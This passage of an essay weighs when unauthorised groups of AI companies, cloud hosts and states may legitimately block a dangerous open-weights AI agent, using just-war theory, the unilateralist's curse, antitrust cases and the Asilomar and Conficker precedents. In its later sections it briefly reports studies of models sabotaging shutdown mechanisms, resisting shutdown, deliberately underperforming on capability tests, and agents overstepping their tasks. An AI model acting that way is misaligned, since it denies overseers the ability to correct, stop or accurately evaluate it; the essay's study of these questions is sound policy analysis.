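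This account has an obvious weakness, because it gives no exact weight to each quality and so lets an intervener judge itself generously. Pattison replies that crises differ too much for a fixed formula, and that ideally a fair international institution would do the judging. Until one exists, he leaves the judging to governments, international organisations, campaigners and public opinion, which largely rejected the American and British case for invading Iraq in 2003. They would find it harder to judge a group of AI companies, because the companies may hold most of the evidence about the model.

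### A standard that depends on information

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, treat access to information as central to legitimacy. They ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization have a right to rule, meaning a right to issue rules and penalise people for breaking them. If an institution has this right, people have a reason to follow its rules without first judging each one on its merits. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set the standard lower than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support.

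Governments' consent does not meet this standard by itself. Many governments do not represent their people, and a poor country can hardly refuse to join an organisation that controls its access to world trade. Even democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane therefore presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, but they add three further tests:

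- It must not persist in violating basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better.
- Its behaviour must match its own stated goals and procedures.

They doubt that the UN met the last of these in the 1990s, when it let Iraq sell oil to pay for food. More than half the companies involved paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges, and UN bodies did not follow their own procedures for supervising the programme.

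Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution passes these tests. The institution must therefore release reliable information, explain its most important decisions publicly, and let critics challenge the terms on which it is held accountable. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that refuses to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer has good reason to walk away even without knowing what is wrong with the car.

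They also warn that an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank has traditionally answered to its biggest donors, which does not ensure that the people its rules affect have any real say. A safety body funded by the leading AI developers could have the same fault, even if it reported to them faithfully.

A group that blocks one agent does not claim a right to rule, because its members are only using their own freedom to refuse and nobody else has to obey them. A company outside the group should look at the evidence and decide for itself whether to join. But the group would begin to rule if it kept a list of banned models, set conditions for taking them off the list, and cut off any company that supplied one. It would then have to meet something like Buchanan and Keohane's standard. Keohane later adapted that standard to situations that lack both a strong government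 and a genuine democratic public, which is roughly the situation such a group would be in.

### Answering for a preventive act

Most responses to an AI release would come before the harm, so a closer model is the scheme that the same two authors had proposed for preventive war, meaning military action against a harm that is neither under way nor imminent. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) argues that such action needs strict rules, because states may otherwise attack without good reason, but that a total ban would leave people exposed to unacceptable risks. A state that wanted to act would first have to sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree to let an impartial body judge its conduct afterwards. If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

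The later review would examine what both the group and opponents of the action had said, and either side could face penalties, so inaction is not automatically safe under the scheme. If AI companies adopted the scheme, a cloud company that kept serving the agent and assured customers that it was harmless would have to defend that assurance, just as the group would have to defend the block.

Powerful states might promise to pay compensation and then break their word. *The Preventive Use of Force* suggests that they put the money in escrow, held by a third party, before they act. The United States and Iran used escrow in the 1981 agreements that ended their hostage crisis. The intervening states might also try to veto an unfavourable report. The Security Council could prevent this by deciding beforehand to treat votes on the reviewers and their report as procedural, because the veto does not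 apply to procedural votes.

By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had lost confidence in the coalition of democracies. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, they still find some reason to think that democracies decide relatively well about intervention, since they have a free press and a public that questions policy. But democratic leaders answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners they might bomb. Russia and China would also probably regard the coalition as a hostile alliance. Their opposition could make it less effective and damage cooperation on matters such as climate change, even if the coalition deserved support.

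Buchanan and Keohane now prefer that a fragile democracy name in advance the states that may intervene if, for example, soldiers overthrow its elected government. Its legitimate government could cancel the arrangement at any time. AI developers could similarly agree, before any release, that a named evaluator may have their models withdrawn if it finds certain dangers. A developer that had signed could hardly object that the evaluator had no standing. Careless developers are the least likely to volunteer, but a cloud company could make signing a condition of renting its processors, as long as it did so before the weights were public.

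### When rivals do the judging

The three rival developers in the release case would gain customers from a block whether or not the agent was dangerous. Pattison would not exclude them for that reason. He distinguishes an intervener's intention, which is the goal it pursues, from its motive, which is its reason for pursuing that goal. A humanitarian intervener must aim to protect people, but it may do so for selfish reasons. He also denies that an intervention is illegitimate merely because the intervener ignored a similar crisis elsewhere.

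His view of motives is reasonable when the facts are clear, as in the release case, where the rivals' greed does not change the 20% risk. But even there, someone has to decide how long the block should last, which users to exempt, and whether the developer's repairs are good enough, and the rivals would profit from being strict on each question. In real cases, the rivals would also help estimate the risk.

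Selective action is more troubling among competitors than among states. A country that rescues people in one place and not another still helps those people, but a company that blocks a competitor's product for a danger it tolerates in its own is applying a standard only to others. Buchanan and Keohane count this kind of mismatch between stated goals and actual behaviour against an institution. A rival that wants to help block the product should first submit its own agents to the same tests.

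Competition law reflects a similar suspicion. A company may usually choose its customers, but an agreement among competitors to refuse someone can be illegal even if each could lawfully have refused alone. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs and set up its own tribunals to deal with violations. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, holding that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying was unlawful. The ruling is an awkward precedent for companies that want to enforce AI safety themselves.

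A safety motive does not automatically excuse such an agreement. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. A later case shows why courts are wary. To keep plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, out of an influential fire-safety code, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the plastic version. It lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Court held that the company responsible was not immune from competition law. It accepted that private safety standards can be beneficial when they rest on objective expert judgement and procedures protect them from members who want to suppress a rival product.

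European law is also strict. It can exempt an agreement that brings wider benefits, but only if the restriction is indispensable and does not eliminate competition, among other conditions. Companies in the United States have had less guidance since December 2024, when the competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

The ten actors could most easily organise a joint block through conditional commitments, but these are suspect under competition law. It would be legally safer for an independent evaluator to publish its findings and for each company to decide alone how to respond, but the block might then collapse. The two foreign states could reduce the difficulty by ordering companies in their territory to stop supplying the agent. Those companies would then be obeying a law instead of carrying out a private agreement, but the orders would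 not bind companies elsewhere.

### The people left out

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their AI rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) welcomes the essay's call for governments to be able to block dangerous models but criticises this international plan. An engineered disease or an AI system that escapes control would also harm countries outside the coalition. Developing countries may be among the most exposed, because many have weak cyber-defences and hospitals that cannot cope with a sudden rush of patients. Yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as places that might receive some of AI's benefits.

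Ryan argues that a closed coalition would struggle to verify what is happening outside it and to persuade other countries to follow rules they did not help write. He prefers the model of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which included rivals as well as allies and was backed by inspectors. He acknowledges that inspection is harder for biological and cyber risks, and that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. He sees these difficulties as a reason to start designing inspections early.

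The point about verification is strong for open weights, because people can run copies anywhere. A group with no members in the countries where most people use the agent will learn little about what it does there. The point about legitimacy depends on what the group does. If it writes rules for the whole world, people everywhere should have a part in making them. A cloud company that merely turns a customer away imposes no rule on people abroad, but its refusal can still hurt them. If the 100 people who depend on the agent live in poor countries and every member of the group comes from a rich one, the people hurt by the refusal have had no say in it.

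Waiting until everyone has a say would be dangerous too. In the release case, an expected 1,000 people would lose the protection of the block if the group waited too long. Even a body with worldwide authority, such as the Security Council, may fail to act. Buchanan and Keohane judge the Council legitimate on balance, despite its secret negotiations and unchecked vetoes, but they deny that it alone may authorise intervention. In their view, an institution loses that exclusive claim if it repeatedly fails at one of its main tasks, obstructs others who would do that task, and is unlikely to improve. People may then try to build a better alternative if they have a reasonable chance of success and a low risk of making matters worse.

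This argument counters the demand to wait, but it does not justify action by every coalition. Buchanan and Keohane use it to defend new institutions with rules, and they reject the coalition of democracies partly because so many countries would oppose it. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major advance in AI, and he wants the most exposed countries to help set the standards for testing. He does not ask anyone to stand by in an emergency. Even without time to organise a vote, a group could act with the members it has, consult hospitals and officials in the affected countries within days, and offer those countries seats in any later arrangement.

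### Two groups that might respond

These considerations favour some groups over others. Suppose two groups are ready to respond in the release case. One consists of the three rival developers, all from one country. The other consists of the two hosting sites, the two foreign states and an independent evaluator that takes no money from developers.

| | Three rival developers | Hosting sites, evaluator and two states |
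|---|---|---|
| What the group can do | Stop the agent from using their models and services | Remove the weights from two sites and order local companies to stop supplying the agent |
| What members might gain | The developer's customers | Protection for the states' citizens, and perhaps a trade advantage; a better reputation for the sites |
| Who judges the danger | The developer's competitors | The evaluator |
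| Whom members answer to | Their owners and the courts of one country | Two electorates, if the states are democracies, and the sites' owners |
| Who has no voice | People at risk in every other country, and the patients | People at risk outside the two states, and patients who live elsewhere |
| Main legal difficulty | Competition law | The states' orders stop at their borders |
| Speed | Probably fast | Probably slower |

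The mixed group has the better claim to decide, mainly because the member that judges the danger gains nothing from a block. Its other members do have a stake in the decision. The hosting sites helped to spread the agent and may want to look responsible, and a state may want to favour its own industry. The group also includes only two states, so it does not represent the whole world.

Effectiveness could still reverse this ranking. Suppose the rivals could lower the chance of disaster from 20% to 12%, while the mixed group could lower it only to 18%. If both responses did the same harm to the people who depend on the agent, the rivals would spare an expected 800 people and the mixed group 200. On Pattison's account, the rivals would probably be the better choice despite their other failings. But they could gain much of what they lack by letting the evaluator decide when to start and end the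 block. If they refused, outsiders would have a reason to doubt their purpose.

### What the group owes beforehand

The group should first notify any authority that might act. Its case for acting depends on every authorised body being unable or unwilling to act in time, and it cannot be sure of that without asking. In the version of the coalition proposal that Buchanan and Keohane find most plausible, the members must tell the Security Council before they act, so that the Council can reconsider. The government of the developer's country has no power to stop the agent in the release case, but it might persuade the developer or pass an emergency law. The group should also notify the competition authorities and the countries where people use the agent.

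The group should also publish its evidence, which lets other experts find mistakes, helps people at risk protect themselves, and makes a pretext harder to maintain. Buchanan and Keohane admit that openness can do harm, since negotiators may take more extreme positions in front of an audience, but they hold that anyone who wants secrecy has to justify it. AI companies could justify it if the details could teach others to misuse the agent. They could then give the full evidence to the evaluator and publish the evaluator's conclusions. Without a similar arrangement, outsiders could not judge the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models.

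The developer should have a chance to reply. Whether it has forfeited its protection against interference is part of the dispute, and its accusers should not settle that without hearing from it. It also knows the system best and may be able to repair it, as Anthropic did after the June directive. Buchanan and Keohane would let states that doubt the need for an intervention put questions to the states that support it, and the developer could question the group in the same way. The hospitals should also have a hearing, because they can tell the group which patients would be in danger. If the harm could begin within hours, the group may impose a short suspension first and hold the hearing immediately afterwards.

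### What it owes during the response

The group should use the least restrictive measure that would work. Neither forfeiture nor the lesser-evil justification covers harm the group could have avoided. If the agent is dangerous only with unrestricted internet access, cloud companies could limit that access instead of shutting the agent down. If hospitals can run it safely under supervision, the group should exempt them until they have a replacement.

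A less restrictive measure may also be less reliable, and then the group has to compare how many people each option is expected to harm. Suppose an exemption for hospitals would protect 60 of the 100 people who depend on the agent but raise the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which would seriously harm an expected 100 more people. The exemption would do more harm than good overall, though someone who gives extra weight to people who are certain to be injured might still favour it.

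The block also needs an end date. A temporary measure easily becomes permanent when nobody has to defend it again, especially if some members profit from it. An end date makes the group show that the danger remains, instead of making the developer or the hospitals campaign for the block to end. If it does remain, as it may well with open weights, the group may renew the block, but it should do so on fresh evidence, for another fixed period, and say what repair or replacement would persuade it to stop. Thirty days might be a sensible first period, because it would give hospitals time to switch and the evaluator time to run more tests.

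### What it owes afterwards

An independent body should then review what happened. The group has acted as accuser and judge, so its own report would have little credibility. International law already has this weakness. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council, but *The Preventive Use of Force* points out that the state writes the report itself and faces no stated consequences for a bad one.

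The reviewers should ask what the block achieved and whether the case for it was credible at the time. The second question matters because a reasonable precaution often looks unnecessary later, as the block would in eight cases out of ten. The members should choose the reviewers and promise them access to records before the block begins, when nobody knows whom the findings will embarrass.

Accountability can begin without a treaty. In *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, Buchanan and Keohane sketch an informal arrangement in which states set out their procedures for drone strikes in advance and justify particular strikes afterwards. An independent ombudsperson with broad authority investigates possible abuses and publicises them. AI companies could appoint one now to investigate their joint refusals. Publicity is a weaker penalty than a fine, but it matters to companies that want customers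 to trust their judgement.

The group also owes compensation to innocent people harmed by the block, for the same reason that a town compensates the owner of a house its firefighters pull down to stop a fire spreading. It would be unfair for a few people to bear the whole burden of protecting everyone else. The group owes them the same amount whether or not a disaster would have happened, because they lose as much either way. A cloud company that never encouraged anyone to rely on its service could argue that withdrawing it infringes no one's rights. Even if that is right, the group planned the block knowing that these people would suffer, which is a good reason to share the burden.

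The money could ultimately come from the developer, because its recklessness made the block necessary, but patients should not have to wait for a lawsuit. The group could put money in escrow beforehand, pay patients promptly and then try to recover the payments from the developer. Escrow would also test the group's sincerity, because rivals that would drop the block if they had to compensate patients may have mainly wanted the extra customers. The developer itself normally has no claim for lost income, but it would have one if the review found that the group had invented or ignored evidence.

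Finally, the group should hand over to an authorised body once one is willing to act. Article 51 again provides a model, since it allows a state to defend itself only until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Buchanan and Keohane would similarly let any nine of the Council's fifteen members cancel an arrangement for intervention, with no veto. The group in the release case stepped in because no law let anyone stop the agent. If the developer's country passes such a law and its new regulator starts work, the group should give its evidence to the regulator and end the joint block when the regulator is ready to take over.

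If the regulator examines the agent and decides to allow it, the group should end its joint refusal, unless the regulator has plainly ignored the evidence or considered only people in its own country. Each company could still decide on its own not to supply the agent, as it could from the start.

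## What if the group is wrong about the danger?

In the release case, all ten actors know that the agent has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A real group would have to estimate the danger and could get it wrong. It might block a safe agent, which would harm the 100 people who depend on it and protect nobody, or it might leave a dangerous agent alone. Guarding against either mistake usually makes the other more likely.

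Perez shows that even an escalator's stop button involves this trade-off. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. Boston's transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons after Steven McCluskey's death. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

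### Why the most alarmed actor decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported one or two dozen rabbits from England, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one had to think it was a good idea. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

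In this model, each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If *N* actors judge independently and each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the project's true value is one standard deviation of the errors below zero. A single actor would go ahead 16% of the time, but with four actors the chance that at least one would is about 50%. This happens even though no actor is selfish and their estimates are right on average.

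Suppose the agent in the release case is actually safe, and each of the ten actors has an independent 5% chance of judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If each actor can do something drastic on its own judgment, such as breaking into servers to delete the agent, the group has the same 40% chance of making a serious mistake. If at least three have to agree before anyone acts, the chance falls to about 1.2%.

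The curse can also lead to dangerous releases. If several developers could publish similar agents, the one most confident that its agent is safe will probably publish first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, finds that the developers most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest incentive to race if they trust their own safeguards more than a rival's.

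### Correcting for the curse

The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. If one cloud company is alarmed by a log that the others haven't seen, showing it to them may settle the matter. But well-informed people can still disagree, and some evidence is dangerous to share.

An actor can also discount its own estimate by asking what it would believe if it learned that everyone else had considered acting and decided against it. In one version of the model, where a typical error has size 1, if there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54. If there are four, the estimate must exceed 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse therefore does not apply to all agents as such. But real companies are unlikely to make this correction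 precisely, because they rarely know how large their errors are.

The remaining remedy is to let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor can follow existing laws and institutions, or call a vote and accept the result. If a vote is impossible, the actor can predict how the majority would vote and act accordingly. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

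It isn't obvious who should vote. Giving votes only to those able to act can skew the result, because people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. A cloud company that had refused from the start to serve the agent because it looked dangerous would have no vote, since it would have no service to withdraw. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone affected, which here would include the patients and the people at risk.

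Deferring to the group can stop whistleblowers from speaking out. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissenters have often brought about progress by acting alone, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend unilateral action in general. The defence is strongest for warnings, because Ellsberg left the public to decide what to do with the information, whereas someone who deletes an agent from a hospital's server makes the decision for everyone else.

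*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains why a mistaken warning often does little damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch such problems. A warning about an AI agent is similar if evaluators will examine the agent before anyone acts on the warning. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where such checks are missing. He describes future AI as all three.

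### The opposite error

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When a plan needs everyone's agreement, the person with the lowest opinion of it decides whether it goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he stays in the underworld. The veto in the UN Security Council has the same effect.

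Suppose the agent is dangerous, each of the ten actors has an independent 90% chance of recognising this, and the block works only if all ten join. The chance that all ten recognise the danger is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The group would therefore fail to stop the agent about 65% of the time, even though each actor is a good judge.

| How many of the ten must be convinced | Chance of acting against a safe agent | Chance of acting against a dangerous agent |
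|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | Almost 100% |
| Three | 1.2% | Almost 100% |
| Six | 0.0003% | 99.8% |
| Eight | Practically zero | 93% |
| Ten | Practically zero | 35% |

The group can act even if some of the actors it needs are not convinced of the danger. If all ten promised beforehand to follow the judgement of any six, they would block a dangerous agent 99.8% of the time instead of 35%, provided everyone kept the promise. That is a lot to ask of the other four, which might have to help harm 100 people to prevent a danger they don't believe in. They would have better reason to accept a short suspension than a permanent block.

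A clear rule may not be enough either. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing and try again if the aircraft isn't properly stabilised as it comes in, but Perez cites research finding that they do so only about 3% of the time.

When one actor can take a measure alone, a false alarm is fairly likely, so the measure should be easy to reverse. For example, a cloud company could suspend the agent for two days while an evaluator examines it. Bostrom and colleagues note that reversible mistakes still waste resources and can lead actors that disagree to keep undoing each other's decisions. A suspension that the company can reverse may also permanently harm a patient who misses treatment during those two days. When a measure needs many actors, inaction is the more likely mistake, so they should agree in advance on what evidence would be enough and how many of them it must convince.

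### Shared reports, rivals and silence

These calculations assume that the actors make mistakes independently. In practice, all ten might rely on the same evaluation report. If they all believe it, they will all be wrong whenever it is wrong. If the report has a 5% chance of wrongly classifying a safe agent as dangerous, the chance that at least one actor raises a false alarm falls from 40% to 5%, but the chance that at least three do rises from 1.2% to 5%. Requiring three signatures would then give no more protection against false alarms than requiring one.

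Early reports can easily be wrong. The first account of the Hugging Face break-in described a single system misbehaving. According to Perez, investigations published in August 2026 found that 700 agents had taken part. AI systems can also mislead their testers. He describes research in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities, including one that researchers had trained to hide a capability unless given a password. Several evaluators using similar tests could all miss such a capability, so a different kind of test may be worth more than another evaluator's sign-off.

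The model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, but the three rival developers would profit from a block. Suppose that, as a result, each rival has a 30% chance of judging a safe agent dangerous, while each of the other seven actors still has a 5% chance. The chance that at least three of the ten wrongly judge it dangerous is then about 10%. If only the other seven vote and three of them must agree, that chance falls to 0.4%, and they would still recognise a real danger almost every time. The rivals could therefore submit evidence but not vote.

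Silence from the other actors is hard to interpret too. A cloud company may have said nothing because it found no problem, or because it didn't want to lose a customer. Suppose that one in 20 agents of this kind is dangerous, and that a single actor, with the error rates used above, concludes that this one is. If nobody else has examined it, the actor has about a 49% chance of being right. If the other nine have examined it independently and found no danger, the chance is close to zero. An actor should therefore find out whether the others have looked before deferring to them.

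### When nobody knows what caused the harm

A group may also be wrong about what kind of danger it faces. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. About 50 people, including current and former American officials and policy analysts, took part in groups of 11 to 14. They played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the President.

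Each session lasted two hours. In the first part, the players learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was responsible. The second part was set a week later. The players then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

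In all four runs, the response players favoured in the first part depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The players thought they could not both mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it. They also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

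They did find some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Players in two of the runs discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some compared this to civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems needed to end the crisis.

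Four discussions are too few to show how often real officials would misjudge an attack. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and nobody played a company. But the exercise identifies a problem that voting does not solve, because a majority can misjudge an attack too. In the release case, the agent might be breaking into computers on its own, or criminals might be planting instructions for it on websites it reads. If criminals are responsible, fixing the weakness they exploit might work better than a block and avoid harming the patients. Securing the computers under attack helps in either case, as Hugging Face's defence showed.

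### What should trigger a response, and whose knowledge counts

Perez asks what evidence should trigger any power to stop a machine, and whose knowledge counts. On an escalator, anyone can see the danger. In a chemical plant, technical standards set the thresholds in advance and trained operators apply them. On a railway, a passenger can raise the alarm, but the driver and controllers check it.

With AI agents, the developer largely judges for itself whether its system has crossed the threshold. Among the instruments Perez surveyed, only South Korea's and Vietnam's have risk-based triggers that do not leave the decision to the company. The developer usually knows most about the system but also has money and a reputation to lose by stopping it. A government's judgement can also be hard to check, as it was with the June 2026 directive, which rested on undisclosed evidence.

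An alarming test result is a good reason to investigate an agent, but a poor estimate of how often it will cause harm. In one set of experiments, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. A separate study that used realistic, harmless scenarios found that models misbehaved to resist shutdown at a rate of about 16%. Perez concludes that such experiments show what models can do, but not how common the behaviour is.

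Businesses that use the agent can help fill this gap, because they see failures that the developer's tests miss. A hospital might notice that the agent keeps taking small steps beyond its task, none of which looks alarming alone. Perez wants European regulators to be obliged to investigate when such businesses present credible evidence, and to give a reasoned decision by a deadline. A self-selected group could promise hospitals that it would do the same.

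### How much evidence each response needs

The evidence for a response should be stronger the more it harms other people and the harder it is to undo. The joint block shows how to calculate the confidence required. Suppose the group doesn't know whether the agent carries the 20% risk of disaster or no risk at all. If the group is only 10% confident that the risk is real, the expected number of people spared falls from 1,000 to 100, the same number as the block harms.

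A lesser-evil justification requires a much better ratio than that. If the group had to spare at least five people for each one it harmed, it would need to be at least 50% confident. The single unchecked alarm had a 49% chance of being right, so it would fall just short. If an equally reliable judge examined the agent independently and also found it dangerous, confidence would rise to about 94%.

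The same reasoning suggests a standard for each of the five responses:

| Response | Evidence it calls for | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A credible sign of danger, reported with its uncertainties | The developer, officials and other experts |
| Refuse alone | A documented finding that the company has examined for itself; less for a short pause | The company's own risk staff, then an outside evaluator |
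| Refuse jointly | At least two independent tests, and evidence of what is causing the harm and whom the refusal would hurt | An evaluator with no stake in the result, and the hospitals that use the agent |
| Interfere with someone else's system | Direct evidence that this particular system is causing serious harm or is about to, and that milder measures would fail | An independent expert beforehand, and a court afterwards |
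| Use force | Near certainty about the danger, its source and what the force would achieve | A public authority, before anyone acts |

The standard for warnings has to be low, because people who see the first signs of danger seldom have proof. Employees of AI developers may be the first to see those signs. Perez notes that California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. People who give warnings should still say how sure they are, since a few confident false alarms could lead others to ignore the next warning.

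Joint refusals need the most organised checking, because they can do a lot of harm and several companies may be relying on the same mistake. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish, but a contract would grant these rights, not a law. An EU scientific panel can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model but cannot force a company to give it access. Open weights make checking easier, because evaluators can test their own copies without the developer's permission. In the release case, the group could give the agent to two evaluators who use different methods and don't see each other's results until both have finished.

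Someone planning a break-in can hardly invite the same scrutiny, because announcing the plan would give the target time to prevent it. But they could show their evidence in confidence to experts who have no part in the plan. If none of them is convinced, the planner has good reason to think they have misjudged the danger more than anyone else who could have acted.

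## How have groups without a mandate acted in practice?

Nobody has yet organised a block like the one in the release case. But scientists, companies and governments have acted against other technological dangers, often with little authority and usually without knowing how likely harm was. Three of the cases predate today's AI systems and are old enough that their outcomes are known.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

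In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined the DNA of a monkey virus to genes from a common gut bacterium. Better techniques soon let researchers copy DNA from almost any organism. Some feared the work could make harmless microbes poisonous, resistant to antibiotics or able to cause cancer. In April 1974 Berg met other leading scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the problem, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They wrote an open letter calling for a pause, and the journal *Science* published it in July.

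Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues signed *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, so they were not wholly self-appointed. But the committee could not order anyone to stop an experiment. Its members controlled only their own experiments and had to rely on their reputations to persuade others.

They asked researchers to suspend the experiments they considered most dangerous. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes these as experiments that involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. They had few data, but the conference concluded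 that the research should resume under strict guidelines, although some of the best-known participants objected. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad then issued such guidelines.

The danger turned out to be small. Berg writes that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. So the moratorium was probably a false alarm, but it did fairly little harm because it lasted about seven months and covered only certain experiments. It mainly delayed researchers, and perhaps affected some patients if it delayed a medicine.

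The public had no vote, although an escaped microbe would have endangered them, and critics complained that scientists were making policy on a matter of public concern. Others objected that the organisers had left out biological weapons, gene therapy and the ethics of genetic engineering. Berg replies that these were distant problems and that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on the immediate risk to health. He also says the participants did not want other people to write the rules, and he counts it as a success that they avoided restrictive national legislation. A critic could see this as an industry acting to prevent outside regulation.

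The moratorium still does well on most tests of legitimacy. The people who called for the pause gave up their own work, whereas the three rival developers in the release case would gain customers from a block. Journalists could report the arguments at Asilomar, and the scientists left it to public agencies to issue the rules. Berg doubts that the same method would settle later disputes, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified food, because economic interests are stronger and opponents are already entrenched. Both are also true of AI.

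### The Conficker Working Group, from 2009

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of machines, including some belonging to the British, French and German armed forces. Each infected machine regularly looked for new instructions at a changing list of internet addresses. Researchers worked out how to predict the list, so defenders could register the addresses before the worm's unknown author did.

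Microsoft, security companies and academics began working together against the Conficker worm in early 2009, without an official sponsor. One member described the American government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members, who also commented on a draft. It describes failures openly, but it is closer to a self-assessment than an independent audit.

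The group got its power from the companies that run the internet's address system. Three of them managed all addresses ending in .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. ICANN, which coordinates the system worldwide, waived its registration fees, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block addresses ending in .cn. By 12 February 2009 the group had registered every address on the worm's list for the next ten days.

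The author responded with a version that would use 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250, spread over more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to enlist the organisations that managed these countries' addresses. Most agreed to help. A few said helping would break their national law, some wanted a court order before blocking an address that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

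Nearly all the members interviewed thought that the group had prevented a major attack, but this is hard to verify because nobody knows what the worm's author intended. The author also bypassed the block in April, installing fake security software on some machines through a route that did not depend on the addresses. Nearly a million computers had already moved to the new version of the worm, partly because the group had failed to register two addresses in March, or three according to another passage in the report. The group had blocked several million addresses by mid-2010, so its known error rate was tiny, but the plan required near perfection. Millions of computers remained infected, and nobody had caught the author.

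The group sometimes shut down a legitimate website because its address happened to be on the worm's list. The Rendon Group found few such cases and says the owners soon got their sites back. According to some analysts, the Chinese authorities took over addresses that already had owners without investigating them first. Some useful people never joined the group. One researcher who arrived more than a month late said "nobody invited us". The Rendon Group attributes this to the group's reliance on personal contacts.

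The Rendon Group acknowledges that some people might question the members' authority to close websites without regulatory oversight, but says that closing them was essential. That may justify the closures, but it does not explain why the sites' owners had to complain to the group that had closed them. The group dealt better with its members' competing interests. Information about infected computers was valuable to companies that sold repairs, so the group stored it at a university, Georgia Tech, under agreements that limited its use.

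The members discussed when to stop as early as February 2009 but never settled the question. In 2010 they were still blocking tens of thousands of addresses a day, although many members were exhausted and some countries had said they would no longer help. A group that blocked an AI agent with open weights could easily end up in the same position, since copies of the agent would remain in circulation.

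### Microsoft and No-IP, 2014

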